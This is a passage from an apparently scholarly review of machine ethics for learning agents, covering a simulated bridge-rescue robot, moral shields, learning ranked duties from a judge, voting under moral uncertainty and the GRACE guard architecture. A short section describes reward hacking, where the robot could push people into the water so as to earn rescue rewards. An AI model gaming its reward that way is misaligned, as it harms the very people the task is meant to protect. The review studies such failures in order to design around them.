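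Moral rewards also add up over time, which the scales do not require. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, describe a hospital robot with enough power to resuscitate the patient in front of it, but not to reach its charger afterwards. If the robot expects more emergencies later, it may maximize its expected total reward by leaving the patient and recharging. They argue that one can construct such a case whatever numbers the designer chooses. Some ethicists would say the robot must help the patient now, and even those who disagree might not want to build a robot that walks away, because people would not trust it. Using the verdict to restrict the robot's actions avoids this trade-off, since the robot then weighs only the reasons present in the current situation.

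## Allowing for risk and for moral uncertainty

A robot that derives its duties only from the facts present ignores how likely each harm is. D is true whether the swimmer has a 10% or a 30% chance of drowning at each step, and B is true whether a collision would certainly or only possibly knock the person off the bridge.

Dargasz tested the consequences by adding chance to the bridge world. The robot had learned to rank rescue above not pushing while training in a version without randomness, and Dargasz did not retrain it for the new versions. Every episode began in the dilemma, where someone on the bridge blocks the way to a drowning person. A collision pushed the person on the bridge off with probability 0.5. The robot always rushed to the rescue.

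| Chance of drowning per step | Rescues in 1,000 episodes | Pushes in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 761 | 456 |
| 0.11 | 719 | 458 |
| 0.3 | 413 | 450 |

The thesis gives 0.1 as the setting for the middle run too, but the next sentence describes a change from 0.1 to 0.11, so the setting was almost certainly 0.11. The rescue counts also fit 0.11 better. The counts for 0.1 and 0.3 fit a swimmer who has to survive about two and a half steps, because 0.9^2.5 is 0.77 and 0.7^2.5 is 0.41. The expected number of rescues is then about 747 at 0.11 and 768 at 0.1, and the actual number was 719.

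### Robust or fanatical

Dargasz counts the robot's steadiness as a strength. The thesis defines moral robustness as a guarantee that morally significant changes in an agent's behaviour are proportional to morally significant changes in the circumstances. A rise from 0.1 to 0.11 is surely trivial, and the robot's behaviour did not change. Dargasz argues that this is an advantage over reward-maximising agents, but did not test whether such an agent would suddenly change its priorities between those two values, because the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues does not apply to these random environments.

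But proportionality also requires the robot's behaviour to change if a change in the odds matters morally. At 0.3, most of the rescues fail, yet the robot pushes people off the bridge about as often as before. An agent that never responds to the odds avoids unwarranted switches, but only by ruling out warranted ones too.

Critics of deontology call it "fanaticism" to refuse to break a rule even to prevent a catastrophe. The usual example is someone who will not torture a terrorist to find a bomb that is about to kill thousands. Dargasz accepts that a strict ranking of duties invites the same charge. For the robot, fanaticism means attempting a rescue regardless of the consequences. If the chance of drowning were 0.8 per step, the estimate of two and a half steps implies that only about 2% of rescues would succeed, yet the robot would still push someone into the river on nearly half of its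 attempts.

Dargasz argues in defence that the judge who taught the ranking did not know the odds, and that putting rescue first is reasonable without knowing them. Keeping the judge ignorant also stops the robot from learning a priority that suits only one simulated map. This defence is fair when a programmer made up the odds. But in a real river, the more frantically someone moves, the less time they probably have left, and Dargasz grants that such evidence should inform the judge.

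### A break-even point for waiting

A short calculation shows when the odds should matter. Suppose waiting one step clears the bridge. Let p be the chance of drowning per step, q the chance that a collision pushes the person off, and r the chance that the rescue succeeds if the robot rushes. Let k be how bad a push is compared with a drowning, so k = 0.5 means half as bad.

Waiting exposes the swimmer to one more chance of drowning, which costs pr drownings on average. Rushing costs qk. Waiting is therefore better when

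k > pr / q.

If the rescue is otherwise certain (r = 1) and q is 0.5, the break-even value of k is 0.2 when the chance of drowning is 0.1, and 0.6 when it is 0.3. Someone who thinks a push is half as bad as a drowning (k = 0.5) should therefore want the robot to wait in the first case and rush in the second.

With the rescue rates from the runs, the break-even values fall to about 0.15 and 0.25, because a swimmer who will probably drown anyway loses less from a delay. With the estimate of two and a half steps, the break-even value peaks near a drowning chance of 0.3 and then declines, so greater danger beyond that point weakens the case for rushing.

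How bad a push is depends partly on what happens next. In Dargasz's tests without chance events, the robot first rescued whoever it had pushed. Suppose it pulls this person out on its next move, so that they face one chance of drowning and the original swimmer waits a step longer. Rushing then leads to q(p + pr) drownings on average. At a drowning chance of 0.1, that is about 0.09, compared with 0.08 for waiting. At 0.3, the figures are about 0.21 and 0.12. Waiting leads to fewer drownings in both cases, so even someone who sees nothing especially wrong in pushing has a reason to wait. This result depends on the bridge clearing after one step and on how likely a push is. If q were 0.2, rushing would lead to fewer drownings.

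The formula also shows why a sudden switch need not be a serious problem. An agent that used it with k = 0.21 and r = 1 would wait at a drowning chance of 0.1 and push at 0.11. The change is abrupt, but at 0.11 the two options differ by only 0.005 of a drowning, so the choice between them makes little difference. Any agent that responds to the odds and has only a few possible actions must switch somewhere, so the important question is whether someone chose the switching point for a moral reason.

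### Letting expected outcomes change the priorities

One of Dargasz's several proposals for a robot that takes risk into account is to count a duty as fulfilled when an action's expected return for that duty exceeds a threshold, τ. For the rescue duty, φ_R, if a successful rescue earns 1 and a failed one 0, the expected return is the chance of success. At a drowning chance of 0.1, the chance of success is 0.76 if the robot rushes and 0.68 if it waits a step. With τ = 0.6, waiting counts as fulfilling φ_R, so the two duties no longer conflict and the robot lets the person cross.

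Dargasz calls τ an ethical hyperparameter, meaning a technical setting that decides a moral question. Dargasz thinks the judge should teach this threshold and be free to have none, since "well enough" already leans toward consequentialism. The threshold also makes the robot's explanations misleading. The robot would report that it was fulfilling its duty to rescue while standing still, and its ranking of duties would no longer explain what it did. A fixed threshold can also be impossible to meet. At a drowning chance of 0.3, rushing gives 0.41 and waiting gives 0.29, so with τ = 0.6 nothing the robot can do counts as a rescue.

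Another proposal uses the version of Horty's logic in which rules can rank other rules. Let T be the statement that some action respects φ_C and still keeps the expected return for the rescue above τ. Two rules then set the order:

- δ5 = T → (δ2 ≺ δ1). If there is time to wait, not pushing comes first.
- δ6 = ¬T → (δ1 ≺ δ2). If there isn't, rescue comes first.

The threshold now appears in the premise of a rule, where anyone can read it and object to it. This is a clear improvement, but someone still has to choose the threshold. If a trained network decides which moves count as safe, someone has to choose its cut-off too.

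A worse problem with these two rules is that T is false both when waiting would ruin a good chance of rescue and when there was never much chance. At a drowning chance of 0.8, δ6 puts rescue first, so the robot pushes someone aside for a 2% chance of success. A better premise would concern how much waiting reduces the chance of rescue, which is pr in the break-even formula.

Dargasz also suggests splitting the duty itself. The present rule, δ2, requires a rescue as quickly as possible, while a new rule, δ2′, would require a rescue before the person drowns. The priority order would be δ2 < δ1 < δ2′. If there is time to wait, the robot can satisfy both δ2′ and δ1, setting aside only the requirement to act as quickly as possible. Because δ2 remains as the lowest priority, the robot still helps someone who is stuck in the water but in no danger. This is the most natural of the proposals, because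 people distinguish between arriving in time and arriving as soon as possible. But when drowning is random, no wait is certain to leave enough time, so the robot again needs a threshold for acceptable risk.

### Uncertainty about morality itself

More observation would pin down the chances p, q and r in the break-even formula, which are facts about the river and the robot, but it would not reveal k. Someone who believes that doing harm is worse than allowing it will choose a higher k than someone who doesn't, even if they agree on all the odds. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) follows the philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues in reserving the term "moral uncertainty" for doubt about moral rather than descriptive matters.

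A single priority order can't represent such doubt, so the robot puts rescue first whether its judge was sure of that ranking or nearly undecided. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, try to build an agent that divides its confidence among several moral theories. Each theory i has a credence Cᵢ, the probability that it is correct, and a function Wᵢ that scores each transition by that theory's standards. The designer sets the credences, perhaps from a survey, and they add up to 1.

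The obvious method is to maximise expected choice-worthiness, which means training the agent on the reward

R(s, a, s′) = Σ Cᵢ Wᵢ(s, a, s′).

This works if the theories share a scale, but there is no agreed way to convert a utilitarian's count of people harmed into a deontologist's measure of wrongdoing. Multiplying one theory's scores by 1,000 leaves its preferences unchanged but can make it determine every decision. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) call an outcome fanatical when a theory with low credence has an outsized effect in this way. The complaint about Dargasz's robot is different, because it concerns following a single ranking regardless of the consequences.

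### A vote between two theories

Ecoffet and Lehman avoid comparing scales by letting the theories vote, with each theory's influence proportional to its credence. They test this on grid-world versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people. In one version, the agent can push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, divert it toward two other people, or do nothing and let it hit X people. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, and treats pushing the man as worse than diverting the trolley.

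In variance voting, one of the two schemes, a theory's vote for an action is its score for that action minus the theory's average score, divided by the standard deviation of its scores. With X = 5 and the choice treated as a single decision, the standard deviation is 1.70 for both theories.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Total at equal credence |
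|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.98 | −1.37 | −0.20 |
| Divert toward two people | −2 | −1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −1.37 | 0.98 | −0.20 |

Diverting the trolley wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%, although neither theory ranks it first. Multiplying all the deontological scores by 10 would not change the votes, but under expected choice-worthiness the same change would make doing nothing win when the two theories have equal credence.

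The trained agent divides each theory's scores by their typical spread across all the situations it encounters, which makes it sensitive to the stakes. If it used only the spread within the current decision, every choice between two options would give votes of +1 and −1, however many lives were involved.

Their other scheme, Nash voting, gives each theory a budget of votes for the whole episode and trains the theories' voting policies against each other. Each policy learns to put all its votes on the action its theory prefers most, so the agent pushes the man when its credence in utilitarianism is 51%, and the compromise never wins. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing the stakes of the second, the policies learned to save some votes for it.

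Variance voting has its own flaw, because an option that no theory favours can change the result. Suppose the agent can divert the trolley from five people to one, or do nothing. Normalised over this single choice, diverting wins if the credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. If the agent also has a "doomsday" button, scored −300 by the utilitarian theory and −10 by the deontological theory, diverting needs a credence of about 89%. Both theories rank the button last, but it widens the spread of utilitarian scores so much that, after normalisation, the difference between one victim and five almost vanishes. Some defect of this kind is unavoidable, because by Arrow's theorem a deterministic voting system that always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must be a dictatorship.

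Choosing a theory at random, with probability proportional to its credence, does not avoid the problem either. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours pressing the button and the agent draws a new theory at each step, the agent has a 63% chance of pressing it within 1,000 steps.

Reinforcement learning involves a series of choices, which adds a difficulty that philosophers discussing single choices had mostly overlooked. In another grid world, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the man. Standard Q-learning calculates each theory's value for a step as if that theory would also determine all the later choices. The utilitarian vote for lying is then too high, because it includes the value of a push that the deontological vote will block. The agent often lies and then doesn't push, which is worse than doing nothing by at least one theory and better by neither. Ecoffet and Lehman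 fix this by scoring each action according to what the agent will actually do afterwards.

The experiments are small, with one training run for each variant, and Nash voting often failed to converge. They do show that an agent can learn moral compromise. The agent can also take its credences as an input, so a designer can change them without retraining it.

### Work since 2025

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, treat uncertainty about outcomes separately from uncertainty about moral theories. They replace credences with a ranking of theories that allows ties, and the vote with a test based on regret. A choice is regrettable under a theory if another choice could foreseeably have led to a better outcome by that theory's standards. The planner adds up each plan's chance of regret across the theories and picks the plan with the lowest total.

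In their example, Hal has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits two hours for a delivery, he dies with probability 0.84. If he steals, both live with probability 0.6, one of them dies with probability 0.3, and both die with probability 0.1. Stealing has the better expected result, but a rule against theft forbids it. With the two theories tied, waiting has a regret score of 0.84 and stealing has a score of at least 1, since the theft is certain, so Hal should wait. That seems harsh, because the score depends on whether there are grounds for regret, not on how serious they are, so a certain theft outweighs a probable death. The planner also needs all the probabilities beforehand, which a reinforcement learning agent usually lacks.

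In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) prompt a language model to rate the available actions instead of writing a score function for each theory. They ask for ratings from five standpoints: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics. They then combine the ratings into an extra reward, using a formula for merging sensor readings, and use this reward to fine-tune an agent that has already learned its task.

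The comparison with sensors is doubtful. The formula gives less weight to a source that disagrees with the others, which makes sense when one thermometer out of five is broken. But a moral theory that disagrees with four others may be the only one that accounts for what is wrong with pushing people. All five ratings also come from the same model. *Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues) cites evidence that language models are overconfident, whereas people are considerably uncertain about moral dilemmas.

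Szabo and Modgil would let credences vary with the situation and the action. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of scarce insulin. The value of the insulin depends on how long a military blockade lasts, which the robot has neither the time nor the computing power to predict well. They therefore cut the weight of utilitarianism to a tenth when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

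They prove that this can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one action above another, the combined ranking must too. Suppose action A scores 10 and 2 under two theories with equal credence, and action B scores 8 and 1, so both theories rank A higher. If the first theory's weight for A falls to a tenth of its original value and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, A's total drops from 6 to about 2.7. B's total stays at 4.5, so B now ranks higher.

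Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, not a defect. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. The result seems instead to come from mixing the two kinds of uncertainty. Doubt about the blockade is a reason to revise the utilitarian score for saving the insulin, since a utilitarian cares about how likely the benefits are, but it is no reason to think utilitarianism less likely to be true. In the invented example, A loses because weight moves to a theory that happens to use smaller numbers, and A's likely outcome plays no part in the calculation.

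## Turning an obligation into action

Whichever way the robot combines its reasons, it ends up with a duty such as φ_R, "rescue". A rescue usually takes several moves, most of which look just like moves in a delivery. Because the robot acts one move at a time, it needs a way to tell which moves currently count as acting on the duty.

### Duties as sequences of moves

Baum and colleagues treat each duty φ as the set of all action sequences that would fulfil it from the current state. Only the first action of each sequence matters for the robot's next step, and First(φ) is the set of these first actions. To act on φ, the robot has to pick its next action from First(φ). To act on several duties together, it has to pick an action that is in First(φ) for every duty φ among them.

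Suppose the robot stands at the northern end of the bridge, a person is on the bridge field directly below it, and someone is drowning on the far side. Then

First(φ_C) = {left, right, up, idle, pull out}

First(φ_R) = {down}

The sets share no move, so the duties conflict. The robot adds ¬(φ_C ∧ φ_R) to W, the statements it treats as true, and the priority order determines which duty it drops. If the swimmer were off the northern shore to the left, First(φ_R) would be {left}. That move is also in First(φ_C), so the robot could respect both duties.

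The test checks only the next move, so it detects some conflicts late. While the robot is three fields north of the bridge, moving down endangers nobody and begins the rescue. The conflict appears only once the robot is next to the person, and by then a detour over a second bridge may take too long.

### Goals and constraints

Baum and colleagues take the sets of first moves as given, but Dargasz has the robot learn them, using one method for moral goals and another for moral constraints.

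A moral goal, such as φ_R, is a duty to bring something about. Dargasz assumes that rescuing someone sooner is morally better than rescuing them later, so the robot should carry out the rescue as soon as it can. A neural network learns a policy for the rescue, and only the move it picks counts as fulfilling the duty. First(φ_R) therefore always contains exactly one move. When φ_R is binding, the rescue network controls the robot, and delivering the package has no influence on the robot's moves until the rescue is over.

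A moral constraint, such as φ_C, is a duty to avoid something while pursuing the task. It usually leaves several moves open. The robot builds a moral shield, which is the set of moves that all its current constraints allow, and the task network picks the best one for the delivery.

When a goal and some constraints are binding at the same time, the robot does not need the shield, because Dargasz proves that the rescue network's move then respects every other binding duty. If the move breached a constraint, no move would satisfy both the goal and that constraint. The robot would then have recorded a conflict, and it could not have accepted both rules in one proper scenario.

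Allowing only one move per goal can make the robot record conflicts that don't exist. Suppose the swimmer is three fields down and three to the right, so going down first is as fast as going right first. The network picks "down", but a child is sitting on the field below, and another constraint forbids running into her. The robot records a conflict, and if rescue ranks higher, it runs into the child, although going right would have taken no longer. Allowing every move that ties for best would avoid this.

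### Duties that agree only in pairs

Dargasz defines conflict between two duties at a time, so this test can miss a conflict among three or more constraints. Suppose the robot is at the foot of the bridge, with railings on both sides. Someone is on the bridge ahead, someone else is close behind, and an ambulance needs the spot where the robot is standing.

| Constraint | Step forward | Step back | Stand still |
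|---|---|---|---|
| Do not push the person ahead | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Do not back into the person behind | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| Do not block the ambulance | allowed | allowed | forbidden |

Any two of these constraints have one move in common, but no move satisfies all three. The same happens whenever three constraints allow {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. A robot that tests only pairs finds no conflict, so it accepts all three rules and builds a shield that allows no moves. It can't use the priority order to fix this, because it has recorded no conflict to settle.

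The flaw can arise only when there are at least three constraints and no goal. A goal's set contains a single move, and any constraint that agrees with the goal must allow that move. So if a goal is among the duties and every pair of duties agrees, all the duties agree together. The bridge world has only one constraint, so the experiments could not have revealed the problem.

The 2024 definition by Baum and colleagues does find the conflict, because it tests every subset of the rules that apply. For the ambulance case, it adds ¬(φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ φ₃) to W. But the robot still can't resolve the conflict by priority. A higher-ranked rule defeats another only if it contradicts it on its own, and here no single duty contradicts another. All three ways of dropping one duty therefore remain proper scenarios, whatever the ranking. The robot picks one at random, so a third of the time it drops the duty to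 the person ahead and pushes them, even if that duty ranks highest. A correction from the judge would not help, since it would only change the ranking. To fix this, the definition of defeat would have to let several higher-ranked rules together defeat a lower one.

Testing every subset also takes longer than testing pairs, since ten applicable rules form 45 pairs but 1,013 subsets of two or more. A builder can avoid most of this work by first checking whether any move satisfies all the duties, because if one does, no subset conflicts.

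### Shields before and after the choice

Shields come from safe reinforcement learning, the study of how to keep agents from taking harmful actions. A pre-shield removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. A post-shield checks the agent's choice and, if it is forbidden, replaces it with either a fixed safe action or the highest-ranked permitted action on a list the agent supplies.

Suppose the task network values "down" at 0.66, "idle" at 0.59 and "left" at 0.53, and the shield forbids "down". The robot idles with either a pre-shield or a post-shield that uses a ranked list. If the post-shield always substitutes "up", the robot backs away, which may be safe but is unrelated to the delivery. Dargasz uses a post-shield with a ranked list and sees no inherent advantage in either type for this kind of agent.

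The shield uses a bridge-guarding network to decide which moves to forbid. This network is a contextual bandit, a learner that picks an action for a given situation and is rewarded only for the immediate result. Dargasz trained it as an adversary to find the move most likely to push someone off the bridge. Training took 30,000 one-step episodes with the robot and the people in random positions. The shield forbids any move that the network scores above 0.8.

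In one typical state of the dilemma world, the network scored stepping down onto an occupied field at about 0.997 and every other action at 0.02 or less. Across all states, only moves onto an occupied bridge field scored above 0.8, so the exact threshold hardly mattered in this world.

It would matter if outcomes were random, because the network learns the average result of each move. If a collision knocked the person off the bridge only half the time, a bridge-guarding network trained in that world would score the collision at about 0.5. That is below 0.8, so the shield would let the robot walk into people on an ordinary delivery. Dargasz's tests with random outcomes avoided this problem because the robot kept the network it had trained in the deterministic world.

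Dargasz points out two further limits. The method assumes that at most one move in each state could push someone, which fails if the robot is on the bridge with one person in front and another behind. It also doesn't plan ahead, so the robot may walk right up to a person as long as its next move doesn't push them. That is acceptable on a grid where the robot can always stop within one move, but a heavy vehicle that brakes only when its next move would hit someone brakes too late. Dargasz suggests replacing the bandit with established methods, such as a safety critic, a network that learns alongside the task policy to estimate the risk of each action.

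### "Never" and "eventually"

A shield forbids particular moves, so it can enforce a duty only if some move would breach that duty. Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of property that a system's behaviour can have over time.

- A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can put things right. "The robot never pushes anyone" is an example, since a push can't be undone.
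- A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it.

To illustrate liveness, Dargasz imagines a river where people cannot climb out but do not drown. The robot ought to pull them out eventually. Even if it has ignored someone for 10,000 steps, it has not violated this duty, because it could begin the rescue on the next step. No single move violates the duty, so a shield has no move to forbid.

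The first-move test has the same weakness. "Idle, then rescue" fulfils the duty, so idling is an acceptable first move at every step, and a robot that checks only first moves can put off the rescue forever. Training a network on discounted reward deals with this in practice, because each step of delay reduces the rescue's value. A builder could also add a deadline, which replaces "eventually" with a safety property such as "never later than 100 steps".

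The distinction between constraints and goals doesn't always match the one between safety and liveness properties, because "nobody ever drowns" is a safety property that requires the robot to act. Dargasz separates it from "nobody is ever pushed" by asking what would happen without the robot. People would still drown, but the robot would push nobody. A shield could in principle enforce the duty to prevent drowning if it were given the time each swimmer had left. Suppose someone will drown in 15 steps and a rescue takes 11. The shield would let the robot continue its delivery for four steps and then forbid everything except the rescue. That prevents the death but leaves the person in the water for as long as possible, which is a good reason to treat rescue as a goal.

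### Training with the shield on

Dargasz found that training the task network alone and adding the shield later can fail completely, although it would keep the delivery task and the moral constraints fully separate. The test world had two bridges, and a person who never moved stood on the one along the robot's shortest route.

| How the task network trained | Deliveries in 1,000 episodes | Pushes in 1,000 episodes |
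|---|---|---|
| Without the shield | 0 | 0 |
| With the shield | 1,000 | 0 |

The robot trained without the shield walked to the blocked bridge and kept trying to enter it. The values from the earlier shield example show why. The network would learn these values with a discount factor of 0.9 if the blocked bridge led to the goal in five moves. "Down" is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.66. Idling is worth 0.59 because it delays going down by one step. A step toward the free bridge is worth 0.53 because the robot would then have to step back before going down, a delay of two steps. With "down" forbidden, the robot idles. The person never moves, so the state stays the same and the robot idles again.

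With the shield on during training, the robot never makes a delivery over the blocked bridge, so the network does not learn to expect any gain from idling next to it. If the other route takes 11 moves, its first step has a value of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and waiting a step lowers this to 0.31. The robot therefore sets off for the free bridge. Emery Neufeld and colleagues had the same difficulty with their normative supervisor.

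The experiment shows that a constraint has to shape how the robot learns its task. This is a difficulty for an agent that should learn its duties from a judge. Dargasz built and trained the networks before the robot had learned any rules, which required knowing in advance which duties the judge would teach and whether each was a goal or a constraint. Dargasz proposes, but has not built, a system that adds a network whenever the judge introduces a new duty and trains it alongside the others.

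### When the reward and the duty come apart

The judge corrects the robot's rules, but the programmer writes the rewards that determine how the networks carry out those rules. Dargasz found that the rules and the rewards did not match.

| Duty | What the judge expects | What the reward encourages |
|---|---|---|
| φ_R, rescue | take the shortest path to whoever fell in first | get everyone out of the water as soon as possible |
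| φ_C, do not push | stay off the bridge while anyone is on it, or stop if already there | avoid actual pushes |

As a result, the robot rescued the nearest person first and followed people onto the bridge at close range. The judge objected to both, although the robot had the right rules in the right order. The robot disregards such objections when it already has the rule and is acting on it. This protects its rules from needless changes, but also prevents the judge from correcting the behaviour.

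The difference can determine whether a swimmer survives. Suppose one swimmer is two moves away and has 15 steps left. Another fell in earlier, is five moves away in the opposite direction, and has seven steps left. If the robot goes to the earlier swimmer first, it pulls that swimmer out on step 6 and the other on step 14, so both survive. If it goes to the nearer one first, it can't rescue the earlier one until step 11, which is too late. But the judge's rule isn't always better. If the earlier swimmer has only three steps left and the nearer one has six, going to the earlier one first loses both, while going to the nearer one first saves one. The robot can't tell these cases apart because its observations don't include the time left.

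A reward can also encourage unwanted behavior, which engineers call reward hacking. Dargasz considered rewarding the network for each person rescued, but expected it to push people into the water so that it could rescue them. Dargasz instead gives the reward only when the water is empty again, so each push delays the reward while someone is in the water. If nobody is in the water, the network could still earn the reward by pushing someone in and pulling them out, so it matters that the rescue network has control only while D holds.

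Under the formula as written, the network also receives its reward when the last swimmer drowns, because drowned people are removed from the map. The program evidently works differently, since it gave the reward 761 times in the test where 761 of 1,000 rescues succeeded.

Dargasz suggests two ways to avoid writing rewards by hand. The network could learn its reward from the judge's reactions to its behaviour, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Or a program could derive the reward from a formula in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until". Learning from the judge would bring the behaviour closer to what the judge has in mind. A formula might produce better rescues than the judge would think of, though people may find them harder to accept. Dargasz proposes starting from a formula and refining it with feedback.

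### GRACE

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, extend this design to other kinds of agent, including language models. Dargasz and Baum are among the co-authors. GRACE stands for "Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt", and it wraps an existing agent in three modules:

1. The moral module uses explicit logical rules to work out which types of action are permissible.
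2. The decision-making module contains the original agent. It receives the list of permissible types and proposes a specific action.
3. The guard checks whether the proposed action belongs to a permissible type. If it doesn't, the guard blocks it and may ask for another proposal or suggest an alternative.

A moral advisor, who has the same role as the moral judge, corrects the rules from outside. Only the moral module has to use symbolic reasoning, so the original agent can have almost any design.

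The rules contain variables, as in "if X is private, protect X", so one rule covers every piece of private information. On the bridge, such a rule could give the robot a separate duty to each swimmer. However, GRACE does not rank instances of the same rule, so it would not determine which swimmer to rescue first.

Jahn and colleagues illustrate the design with a hypothetical therapy chatbot. The chatbot starts with a rule to protect private information and a higher-ranked rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is private, so the moral module permits only actions that protect it, and the chatbot does nothing. The advisor objects that the chatbot should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above the privacy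 rule.

The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene. This request conflicts with the duty to report, and no ranking settles which takes priority. Dargasz's robot would choose at random. GRACE passes both options to the decision-making module, which may consider how serious the danger is and how likely an intervention is to work. That is better than choosing at random, but the module may also consider its own task. The task can therefore settle the hardest moral conflicts, even though the design separates moral reasoning from it. If a company had trained the chatbot to keep patients in conversation, for example, that aim could decide whether anyone calls for help.

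If the chatbot decides to call for help, the guard checks the number and can block the call if it isn't to an emergency line. This check has the same problem as the first-move test, because dialling the right number only begins a report. The chatbot still has to say where the patient is.

The worked example in the longer version of *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* has another problem. After the second message, the permissible types are "follow the wish" and "report the harm". Privacy is missing because the duty to report defeats it. But if the chatbot follows the wish and reports nothing, it has no need to reveal the patient's location, so privacy should apply again. Yet telling the patient's employer where the patient is would still pass the guard, as long as this did not count as intervening.

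The guard also allows any action that fits at least one permissible type. If the chatbot had to protect an address and also avoid discussing the patient's family, an action that did only one of these could pass. The moral shield keeps only moves that satisfy every binding duty. To prevent this problem, GRACE would need to combine compatible duties into a single type.

When the advisor objects to an action, the moral module checks whether the action complied with what the module had permitted. If it did, the rules need correcting; otherwise, the module passes the complaint on to the decision-making module or the guard. Dargasz's robot cannot pass on complaints this way. The check helps only if the guard and the advisor use the same standard of compliance. A robot that rescues the nearest swimmer first might well comply by the guard's standard, and the complaint would then lead to a change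 in rules that were not at fault.

There is little evidence yet on how well GRACE works. Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept programs from January 2026, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, as evidence that the approach is feasible, but they report no results for either. They are building a full version and plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces task performance and adds to computing time, how reliably the agent keeps to its constraints, and whether it can learn from real human advisors. For reinforcement learning, Dargasz's bridge experiments provide some evidence about the underlying design. Guarding a language model is harder, because the guard would have to judge whether a passage of text respects a patient's wish.

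## Teaching the agent its reasons

A robot that starts without rules has no duties and acquires them only through corrections from the moral judge. In the design by Baum and colleagues, the judge receives the state, its labels and the move the robot has just made. If the move breached no duty, the judge returns nothing. Otherwise it returns a pair (φ, X), where φ is the duty the robot should have fulfilled and X is the fact that grounds it. For example, "You should have rescued her, because she was drowning" becomes (φ_R, D). People already criticise each other in this way, so Baum and colleagues expect that a human could easily act as the judge.

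The robot then updates its reason theory:

1. It adds the rule X → φ if it does not have it yet.
2. It ranks this rule above every rule in the proper scenario it was following.
3. In Dargasz's version, it also adds every ranking that follows from the others.

### From no rules to a ranking

Three corrections are enough to teach the bridge robot to put rescue first.

| Scene | Rules the robot follows | What it does | Correction | What it learns |
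|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on the bridge | none | steps forward and pushes | (φ_C, B) | δ1 |
| Person drowning, bridge empty | none | carries on with the delivery | (φ_R, D) | δ2 |
| Person on the bridge blocks the way to a drowning person | δ1, chosen at random | waits | (φ_R, D) | δ2 ranks above δ1 |

The first two corrections add no rankings, because the robot was not following any rules. After the third, {δ2} is the only proper scenario in the dilemma.

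The third lesson depends on luck. If the robot had drawn δ2, a judge who puts rescue first would not have objected, and the two rules would have stayed unranked. On average, a judge who watches every step has to wait two draws for this lesson, while a person who saw only one draw in ten would have to wait twenty.

Dargasz gave the robot 100 episodes of feedback from a programmed judge so that it would encounter conflicts as well as the simpler scenes. Afterwards, the robot's stored theory contained both rules in the intended order.

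This way of learning is dangerous outside a simulation. The robot in the table pushes one person into the river and ignores two others before it has learned what to do. But the judge needs only a state, its labels and a move, so a builder could have the robot submit a proposed move to the judge before making it, at least when the robot has several proper scenarios to choose from.

### A practice borrowed from the courts

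The idea comes from Canavotto and Horty's *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022), which Baum and colleagues cite as their inspiration. It borrows from the common law, where courts decide one case at a time and later courts must respect the earlier decisions. In a talk of the same title, Canavotto (2023) described norms developed this way as "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances", and discussed a robot childminder as a possible application. Nobody has to write a complete code of conduct for the childminder in advance. Canavotto calls the underlying theory the "reason model of precedential constraint" in an abstract in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023).

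Canavotto gives the details in *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases*. Each fact in a case favours either the plaintiff or the defendant. The court decides for one side and cites as its reason one or more facts that favour that side. The decision ranks this reason above every opposing reason in the case. Later courts may not contradict earlier rankings.

The model fits the bridge if the two sides are "go now" and "wait".

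| Case | Facts in favour of going now | Facts in favour of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | someone is drowning; a second person is drowning | someone is on the bridge |
| 2 | someone is drowning | someone is on the bridge; that person is a small child |
| 3 | someone is drowning; a second person is drowning | someone is on the bridge; that person is a small child |

In case 1, the judge decides that the robot should go, and cites only that someone is drowning. This ranks "someone is drowning" above "someone is on the bridge". In case 2, another judge wants the robot to wait. This judge cannot cite only that someone is on the bridge, because case 1 has settled that comparison. But the judge can cite both that someone is on the bridge and that this person is a small child, since there was no child in case 1. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent.

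The agents' update is simpler in two respects. It ranks the cited rule above every rule the robot was following, even those that did not oppose it, and it does not require the judge to be consistent. If the judge in case 2 cited only B, the robot would record that δ1 ranks above δ2 even though it already had the opposite ranking.

Real courts do contradict each other. Once they have, a requirement to keep the whole record consistent would rule out every further decision. Canavotto therefore studies a weaker requirement, suggested by Horty, that a decision must add no new contradictions. Under this requirement, at least one decision is always permissible, and a court never has to decide for both sides at once.

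Suppose the second judge cited only the person on the bridge. In case 3, a judge who wants the robot to wait cannot cite only that person, because this would rank the person on the bridge above two drowning people, and case 1 implies the reverse. A judge in case 3 may tell the robot to wait because of both the person on the bridge and the child, or to go because two people are drowning.

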